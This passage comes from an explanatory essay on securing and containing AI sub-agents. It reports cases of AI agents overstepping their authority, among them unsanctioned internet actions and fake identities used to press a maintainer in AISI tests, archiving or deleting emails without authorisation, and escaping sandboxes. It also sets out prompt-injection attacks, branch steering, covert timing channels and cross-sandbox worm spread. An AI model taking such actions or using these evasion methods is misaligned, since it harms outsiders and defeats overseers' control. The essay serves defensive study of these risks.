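Other successors report similar gains over CaMeL. For the agent in the table above, *Kairos* completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks, nearly as many as with no defence, and let 1.3% of attacks succeed. It also uses a second language model. *SecureClaw* completed 59 of the 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, though CaMeL still had the lowest attack success rate. If a task can tolerate a rare failure, these are probably better choices than CaMeL. A company that needs a guarantee against every possible worker can't get it from a component whose judgments may be wrong, such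 as a language model.

### False values and plans that depend on the data

A restricted format or a fixed plan keeps instructions out, but a worker can still return a false value in the right format. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program covering what might appear, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it", and a quarantined model reports what is on the screen.

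Researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported a cookie notice, the program clicked on it as planned, and the agent landed on a website the attacker had chosen. They call this branch steering because the attacker selects among paths that the planner wrote. Two additional checks, one comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and the other asking a second model, did not stop every such attack. Policies help little here because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

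A worker can return false values even when there is no attacker. In the maintenance tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a worker that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The orchestrator's program, written before the answer arrived, continued as normal. Checking where a value came from doesn't establish that it is correct, so correctness needs a separate check.

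Planning in advance is also harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. The computer-use programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program was fallbacks that never ran. Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Token use rose to 1.88 times the undefended level with CaMeL and 29.6 times with FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step.

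Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be, with references standing in for unknown values. Tasks that depend on the data fit this approach badly. Forwarding the last three emails to a colleague is data-independent, but "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is not, because the list determines what the agent should do. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks depend on the data, compared with about 43% of the banking and chat tasks.

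If outside text has to determine the plan, whoever wrote the text has some control over the agent, but the designer can decide how much. An agent that sorts incoming email might choose, based on each message, whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the message to a colleague. With three options, the sender controls about 1.6 bits of the plan. However, a person has to handle any request that the options don't cover.

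## When can a result be checked whatever its source?

Labels and restricted formats limit what a worker's answer can do, but the answer may still be wrong. Some tasks have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The system can check these answers directly, so it hardly matters which worker found them.

A standard example is the logic problem 3-SAT. Each variable is either true or false, and a solution must meet every condition in a list, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to search, but a short program can check a proposed solution by going through the list once. The check works equally well whether the proposal came from a careful model, a hijacked one or a random number generator.

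A checker is sound for a property if it accepts only results that have the property. If a system discards everything that such a checker rejects, the claim "every result the system uses has this property" holds for every possible worker, so the system is adequate for that claim in the sense defined earlier. A sound checker can guarantee that the kind of answer it covers is true, which no boundary can do for a free-text answer.

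The guarantee covers only the solutions a worker returns. A worker can still return nothing or claim that no solution exists, and no known form of evidence for that claim is always quick to check.

### Programs that carry a proof

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied this idea to software from strangers. Some programs run much faster inside an operating system's kernel, where a faulty one can corrupt everything else. A signature would show who wrote the program, but Necula considered that weak protection, since even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The host asks for a proof instead:

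1. The host publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each.
2. The producer uses the program and the policy to compute a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the program with the proof.
4. The host computes the formula again from the program it received and checks the proof against it.
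5. If the proof is valid, the host runs the program with no further checks.

If someone alters the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer fits. In the rare case that it does, the altered program also obeys the policy. The host has to trust its policy and the software for steps 4 and 5. The core of the proof checker was only a couple of pages of code. Programs that sorted network traffic and were checked this way ran ten times faster than equivalents in a language that checked each memory access as it happened.

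One of Necula's example programs adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only permitted memory and returns a whole number if it finishes, but not that this number is the sum.

Writing the proofs was the hard part, and Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have since made proofs much easier to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considered writing proofs one of the best uses for these models, because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

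In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof checker Lean. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. In early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Lean checked every step in the final proof, so these failures are no reason to doubt the theorem.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, together with a Lean proof. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every such c, though running it still takes far longer than checking a solution. Two days later the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it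 was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof himself. Two researchers had already posted simpler proofs, so the Lean proof was not the only reason to believe the result.

The same method works for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. Each program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB, within a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. This does not prove that the libraries are secure in every respect, and a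 library that returned wrong answers without triggering one of these failures could still pass.

### The checker and the statement

The checker and whatever it runs on stay in the trusted computing base even when the worker is removed from it. The checker also needs a list of the assumptions a proof may use, because otherwise a worker could prove anything by assuming it. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

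A proof about a program doesn't cover the other software the program relies on. A researcher writing on kirancodes.me tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that users of HACL*, a verified cryptography library, found bugs in the unverified code that adapts it to different machines. Users also have to trust the compilers, so Thompson's problem applies here too.

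The statement being proved is harder to get right than the checker. This was easy for Fermat's theorem because Lean's main library already contained its statement, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved the same one. The exponential-time results were new, so no such statement existed. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic left it to AI models to judge whether the Lean proof matched the printed proof. That comparison matters to anyone who relies on the details of the printed version, but not to someone who relies only on the Lean theorem.

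With software, the gap between the formal specification and what people wanted can be much wider. Here is a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, that should return the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line states what must be true when the program finishes. The verifier accepts this program because 0 is at least 0, but the program returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7. A better specification would require r to be in the list and no number in the list to exceed r. Without the first requirement, a program could return any number that was large enough.

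Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, looked for such gaps in code by Claude Opus 4.7. They used another group's published method to generate ten Dafny programs for each of 164 simple problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no `ensures` line, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The verifier had established lesser facts, such as that the programs terminate. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" figure, since the published method never asked for a proof of correctness. An `ensures` line can also be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

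Their own system accepts only programs tied to a specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. If the tools and tests were sound, the failed programs' specifications missed part of what the task required.

A worker that writes both the specification and the proof can choose something easy to prove. When the head of Claude Code had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, a couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but not that such a run shows the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point doesn't depend on their expertise. In a zero-trust design, someone other than the worker has to decide what statement is to be proved, and the system has to confirm that the worker proved that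 statement.

Writing the trusted definitions may be the hardest part of formal verification for people. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude produced proofs with little human help, while writing the definitions took more effort than the proofs. The project's reviewers compared the English and Lean versions of each theorem side by side.

### Tests

Most software has no proof of correctness, only tests, which compare its results on particular inputs with the expected ones. Like a worker's clean record, passed tests only help predict behavior on similar inputs. They can't rule out a fault that a hostile worker has designed to be triggered by one secret input.

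The Anthropic project shows that even heavy testing can miss many bugs. The libraries had already been through fuzzing, which runs code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications covering every input up to the size limit. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), trying to prove that the libraries met these specifications exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proof also took a lot of work, at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

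A worker can also pass tests without doing the task. If it can read the tests, it can write a program that stores the expected answers and returns nonsense for everything else. If it can edit them, it can make them accept any program. The harness should therefore keep some tests where the worker can't read or change them. It should also run the tests in a sandbox, because the program being tested is untrusted code.

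One advantage of tests over proofs is that they can reveal a bad specification, because the expected answers may come directly from someone who knows what the program is for. The hidden tests did this for Vempaty and colleagues.

### Second opinions and votes

When good tests don't exist, developers often ask another model to review the work. The reviewer is also untrusted, because text in the work may redirect it and it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

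*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as reviewers.

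Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. The paper traces some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

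Taking a vote among several models helps only as far as their errors are independent. If each of three voters is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If the three voters always make the same errors, the majority is wrong with probability 0.1, as often as a single voter. The middle column of the table assumes that all voters give the same answer on a random half of the questions and make errors independently on the rest.

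| Voters | Independent errors | Shared answers on half the questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding voters soon stops helping in the middle column, because no number of them can remove the shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since someone without the answer key wouldn't know which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, although with 15 models answering, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If answers were easy to check, a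 system could find a right answer that only one of the 15 models gave and that a majority vote would discard.

All these figures describe accidental errors, but an attacker can cause several workers to make the same error. If three workers read the same hostile page and it misleads them all, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

### Work without a cheap check

Much of what people want from sub-agents has no automatic checker like Lean. Even in mathematics, where standards of correctness are unusually clear, a proof has no easy check until someone translates it into a formal language. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several experts examined it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

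If a worker returns a report with 200 factual claims and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 33 hours, which may be longer than doing the research by hand. If five of the claims are false and the person checks a random 20, there is a 59% chance of missing all five. If a hostile worker planted just one false claim, the chance of missing it is 90%.

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source and recalculate a total, whichever worker wrote the report. But a report can quote its sources accurately and still leave out a study that contradicts its conclusion. To find that omission, the checker has to search the literature again.

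Judgement is harder still to check. If a worker recommends one of three research projects, a laboratory that follows the advice may wait years to see how that project turns out and may never learn what the other two would have produced.

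## What can an intact boundary not prevent?

A worker can still do harm, or do nothing useful, inside a boundary that works exactly as specified. This is true even if the sandbox holds, the proxy refuses every connection its rules forbid, and no password leaves the credential store. It is partly because some kinds of requirement are mathematically impossible for any monitor to enforce, and partly because it is hard in practice to write rules that permit only what their authors intend.

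### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out the limits of monitors such as a policy enforcement point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider's monitor observes a single run and halts the program if its next step would break the policy. It has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

The monitor therefore has to judge each run on its own. If S is the set of all runs a program can produce, an enforceable policy must have the form

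S satisfies the policy if and only if every run σ in S is acceptable.

The monitor also has to act in time, so every unacceptable run must have a definite step after which nothing could make it acceptable. Policies that meet both conditions are safety properties, the "this never happens" kind used in the definition of an adequate boundary. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

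| Kind of requirement | Example for a worker | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something never happens | It never sends a message after reading a private file | Yes |
| Something eventually happens | It eventually pays every valid invoice | No |
| Something happens by a certain time | It pays every valid invoice by Friday | No, although this is a safety property |
| Runs compare in a certain way | Its replies would be the same whatever a secret file said | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

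If an invoice has no deadline, a monitor can never establish that a worker has failed to pay it, because the worker might still pay later. A deadline makes the violation detectable, but the monitor can only halt the worker, which doesn't get the invoice paid on time. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a 2026 paper that applies this theory to tool-using agents, notes that monitors able to suppress and reinsert actions can enforce more. A monitor could even pay overdue invoices itself, but it would then have to work out which invoices are valid, which was the worker's job.

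A monitor that watches a single run can also miss a leak of secret information, because detecting the leak may require comparing that run with others. Suppose a scheduling assistant has read a confidential file about a merger. It offers an outsider a meeting on Tuesday if the merger is going ahead and on Wednesday if it is not. Neither reply is improper by itself, but the choice of day depends on the secret. The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of no messages after a file read, but that also blocks harmless messages. Taint labels can be too strict in the same way, because they can block a value for where it came from even if it reveals nothing. Schneider's limit does not apply to methods that analyse a whole program before it runs. For instance, the proof for the LLMbda language compares what an observer would see under different secrets.

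*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) extends the point to guards that check an agent's tool calls one at a time. Some rules can only be broken by a pair of runs. For example, a worker should treat two job applicants with identical records alike. Accepting one and rejecting the other breaks that rule, but either decision is normal by itself, so a guard that stopped either run would also stop legitimate ones. The paper proves that if a guard checks calls one at a time and never raises a false alarm, it detects none of these violations, whatever model makes the decision. Nine language models acting as judges approved a violating example almost every time when they saw its actions separately, but flagged it when they saw both runs together. Comparing runs can therefore work, though none of the six guardrail systems the paper surveys does it.

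### Leaks through side effects

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves wrong output as evidence, but a leak usually leaves none. The confinement problem is how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller.

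Lampson listed several ways the program could leak data. It might store the data until the owner next calls, write it to a file the owner can read, or encode it in the bill for its services. It might also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information. Even with noise, a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

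A sub-agent could leak data through the timing of its permitted requests. Suppose it may send 100 requests a day to one outside service, always with the same wording, and an observer can distinguish 16 possible moments for each request. Each request then carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the sub-agent can leak 400 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a gigabyte of customer records would take about 55,000 years, but leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take only 32 requests, or less than eight hours.

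The harness could close this channel by sending requests on a fixed schedule, with a dummy request whenever the worker has none. Lampson called this masking, because the caller determines what enters the channel. Masking slows the worker and wastes requests, and it works only for channels the designer has found. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. A less wasteful alternative is to limit how much a channel can carry, for instance by capping the number of requests. Such a limit helps protect a large database, but a short secret can still leak, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox altogether.

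### What a permitted destination allows

An attacker has little need for a covert channel if an ordinary connection can carry the data out. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published an attack that sent users' files out through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the attack to a known flaw that Anthropic had left unresolved.

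Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which permits every function that anyone can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. In this case, the functions included storing files in any customer's account. A company that allows a code-hosting site so that its workers can download libraries may also let them open accounts, post comments and propose changes to strangers' projects. The site's owner can add more functions later without any change to the allowlist.

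Anthropic had to put the repaired proxy's token check inside the virtual machine because, on its own servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. Anthropic also warns that when hostile content leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, so logs are little help afterwards.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, gave agents much broader access in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models tried to solve tasks on two simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the model makers' filters against hacking.

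Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, which made a public website the kind of shared storage that Lampson warned about.

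AISI found no resulting real-world harm. No agent escaped the test environment or tried to, so the runs provide little evidence of how well the sandbox would have withstood an attempt. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It does not yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

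Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network restrictions and, given that, found the result "entirely unsurprising". This criticism is fair. The boundary was never adequate to ensure that no agent contacts a stranger, because a worker inside it could still do so, though it may have been adequate to protect AISI's own systems. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this one, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

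### Permitted but not intended

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the AISI case an "authority failure" rather than a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls. The agent could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. Cowork's access to the API was also broader than intended, and the same problem occurs in much more ordinary work.

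Suppose a user asks an agent which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several messages and deleted a few. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions. Each task could be done properly, but the sandbox also allowed the unauthorised action. Across 6,864 runs, with four models and three harnesses, agents overstepped 19.2% of the time. The rate was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so even a perfect filter for attacks would have left most of the overstepping in place.

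The tasks start from known failures, so 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. However, the researchers did not assign which agents would consult the user, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied the same gap between two agents that share a system. Each agent had a written assignment covering its own software release, but its account could also cancel the other's jobs. In the main experiment, each of three models had 52 runs per combination of conditions. No agent interfered when its menu of options left out the other's jobs, even though it still had the tool to do so. When the menu listed those jobs with the payoff for interfering, and the reward depended on beating the other agent, the three models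 interfered in 18, 48 and 52 of their 52 runs. Two newer Claude models did not interfere in any of 100 runs across related tests. They mostly cited harm or fairness, and less often that the jobs belonged to someone else.

In a second simulation, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared slot. Without a defence, one agent made the other miss a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs with one model and 14 of 40 with another. Kanchi then added a monitor that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent, and the missed deadlines fell to zero. An agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, because the monitor allowed actions on an agent's own incidents. When a language model checked the actions instead, one such exaggeration caused a missed deadline.

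Kanchi argues that organisations cannot achieve least privilege for each task at scale, because assignments change hourly and permissions change slowly. The experiment somewhat weakens this argument, because once someone had written the assignments in a form that software could check, the monitor enforced them without model calls or added delay. But Kanchi had deliberately kept the assignments simple, and an organisation whose teams share responsibilities would find its own much harder to write.

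### Harmless permissions that combine

A designer may find each permission harmless yet miss what they allow together. An earlier example gave a worker a tool that returns only a company's total payroll, to keep individual salaries hidden. This works for a single total, but the worker can request totals for different months. If the total was €412,000 in April and €418,000 in May, and the only change was one new employee, the worker can infer that this person earns €6,000 a month.

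"Nobody obtains both totals" is a safety property, so a monitor that records the first request can refuse the second. But if two workers each ask for one total and the harness keeps a separate history for each worker, neither history contains a violation. The payroll tool receives both requests, so the rule has to be there. Someone also has to anticipate the combination, and 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

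Agents sometimes find such combinations without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used public link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact from these and similar cases. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

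### Writing the intention down

Designers can reduce the gap by limiting what workers' tools can do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) criticises software that decides which tools an agent may use but does not authorise each call. If an agent has a refund tool and the system accepts any well-formed amount and recipient, the agent decides who gets the money and how much. A better tool would check both against the company's records, as the invoice system's payment tool does.

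Permissions can also be set for each task. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a language model draft a short-lived permission, called a lease, from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tools' descriptions and the running environment. Each source may fill in only its own fields, and a lease can narrow the user's authority but never widen it. Ordinary code checks the lease before any action takes effect. This confines the model's mistakes to actions the user could have authorised, but the model might still misread the request and draft a lease for one the user did not authorise.

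Making actions reversible helps when the rules turn out to be wrong. A worker can draft an email for someone else to send, or move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. The user whose agent deleted emails too early would lose only a few minutes. Reversal cannot help once a secret has left the company or a stranger has read a deceptive message.

All these measures require someone to state the intention precisely. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on data, tools, scope and time. For the email request, the agent might read only this inbox, have no tool for deleting or archiving, produce only a list, and stop once it has delivered the list. The user's one-sentence request left almost all of these limits implicit.

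Even a well-stated rule has to match the system it governs. Schneider points out that "no messages after a file read" works only if the rule's author has identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. A policy may also need many rules. *Tether* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions against a formal policy, needed 24 for its benchmark, plus many allowlists and exemptions. Its developers warn that realistic policies quickly become complex and error-prone, so they proved that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, could break any of seven safety requirements. The proof excludes any mistake in the 24 rules that would allow a violation of those requirements, but people still had to choose the requirements.

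The more often a task recurs, the more of this work is worthwhile. A company that processes thousands of invoices can justify spending weeks on the rules for its payment tool. Someone who wants an inbox tidied once will write a sentence, and either that person or a model has to turn it into permissions.

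## Does containment hold against very capable workers?

A boundary is mostly software, and software has flaws. Most workers never look for them, but one that is good at hacking might find a flaw and get out. People who study advanced AI were arguing about this years before anyone had built such a worker.

### The debate over boxing

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. One weak point is the people who read its answers. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the part of a confined AI in conversations with people who played its gatekeepers. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy report in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that he persuaded gatekeepers to release the AI although they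 had a financial incentive to refuse, and that others later repeated the result.

Yampolskiy proposed in 2012 that a boxed AI should give only multiple-choice answers, much like the restricted formats for sub-agents. But *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", since a box that lets no information out does no useful work.

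Babcock and colleagues wanted to make tests of advanced AI safer with something cheaper than a perfect box. They imagined an AI that learns to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number it can store. An AI might do the same, then look for bugs in the software that runs the game, because controlling the host machine could push the score higher. It would then have escaped two restricted environments without wanting to be free. Anthropic has seen a mild version of this, in which Claude models "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

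The obvious way to test whether a model will try to escape is to run it, which is risky if it might succeed. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container that would stay secure even if the AI were far more intelligent than its developers expected. No existing tool met that standard, since researchers kept finding flaws in sandboxes and virtual machines, but Babcock and colleagues thought that layering several such tools could help considerably.

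They also sorted protective measures by how much of a burden they impose. An easily reached off switch is "light" because it imposes almost none, while restricting the AI to multiple-choice output is "heavy" because it makes the AI much less useful. The heavy measures had the best chance of providing a theoretical guarantee, but competing developers seemed unlikely to adopt them.

### A proof about arbitrary programs

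Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever its program would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm, that can tell for any program and input whether running it will do harm. Suppose Harm exists. Take any program T and input I, and build this program from them:

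```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

T runs in isolation, so `halt_harm` does harm only if T finishes. Applying Harm to `halt_harm` would therefore show whether T ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program and input, so Harm can't exist. To extend the result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes the machine can run any program and has at least one operation that harms people.

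*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published within weeks by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but points out that engineers only have to judge the program they built, which they can design to be easy to judge. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have also formally verified an operating system.

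Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that verification works only for highly restricted programs and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answered that even an AI better than people at every task people routinely face does not need to run arbitrary subroutines.

Even *On Controllability of AI*, which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes that the impossibility proof covers only arbitrary programs. Many sub-agents do run arbitrary programs, because developers give them a command line, but the boundary around them doesn't have to. A proxy with an empty allowlist refuses every connection without predicting what the worker will do. This blocks harmless connections too, whereas the proof's definition of a control strategy requires it to let harmless programs run. If the boundary removes the harmful operation,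 `halt_harm` does no harm whether or not T finishes. In practice, containment depends on whether real proxies, kernels and processors work as designed while a capable worker is trying to break them.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got past isolation controls during an evaluation and reached another company's systems.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, published in September 2026, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mostly assesses other people's arguments, but he adds a worry about groups of agents. Agents in separate sandboxes discovered that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green calls this "the two halves of a worm" in a passage that Willison quotes. A worm is a program that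 spreads from machine to machine. Here one half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text to the next one. The same thing could happen through email, Slack or shared documents, with people's personal agents instead of sandboxed ones. OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will pass on injections that copy themselves, though Green knew of no cases outside tests.

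Designers usually check a boundary one worker at a time. Two workers in sound sandboxes that share a writable cache form a different system, and designers have to establish its safety separately.

Others blamed the quality of the sandbox. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, thought an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same on most networks. He thought the episode was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

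Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. Its engineers spent most of their review effort on the new parts they had built around the isolation software, because skilled attackers had been testing the isolation software for years. Even so, their own proxy was the part that failed. They concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". A forum commenter in *deepy's shortform* similarly judges that escaping both gVisor and a hypervisor is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy.

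But the good record of mature isolation software, like a worker's clean record, comes mostly from workers that weren't trying to escape, so it is weak evidence about one that is. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes more direct evidence from the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested whether an ordinary virtual machine could hold the model GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model escaped so often that the tester no longer doubted it could. According to the tester, an off-the-shelf virtual machine offers too much to attack, and even a harmless feature such as a display adds to it.

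These findings are compatible. Software that has survived years of attacks probably has fewer flaws than a newly written proxy, and a strong model may still find one of the remaining flaws. Engineers with limited time should first review the components they wrote themselves, but they can't assume the mature ones are secure.

A boundary can also fail because someone leaves it open by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, which better isolation software would not have prevented.

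*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers have largely treated the year's incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models pursue what people intend. These researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between them and the cybersecurity community. Simple arithmetic suggests why a designer can't ignore either group.

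### The cost of an imperfect boundary

Let p be the probability that a worker fails dangerously in a given run, and q the probability that a failure gets through the boundary. A contained failure costs L_in and a breach costs L_out. The expected loss per run is

p[(1 − q)L_in + qL_out].

Suppose p and q are both 0.001, a contained failure costs $1,000 and a breach costs $100 million. Then the expected loss is

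0.001 × [0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $100,000,000] ≈ $101.

About $100 of this comes from breaches and $1 from contained failures. In a million runs, the company should expect about a thousand failures, one of which is a breach that costs nearly a hundred times as much as all the others combined.

| Situation | p | q | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.001 | $101 |
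| The worker fails half as often | 0.0005 | 0.001 | $50 |
| A failure is half as likely to get out | 0.001 | 0.0005 | $51 |
| Perfect boundary | 0.001 | 0 | $1 |
| Perfect boundary, worker always fails | 1 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Imperfect boundary, worker always fails | 1 | 0.001 | $100,999 |

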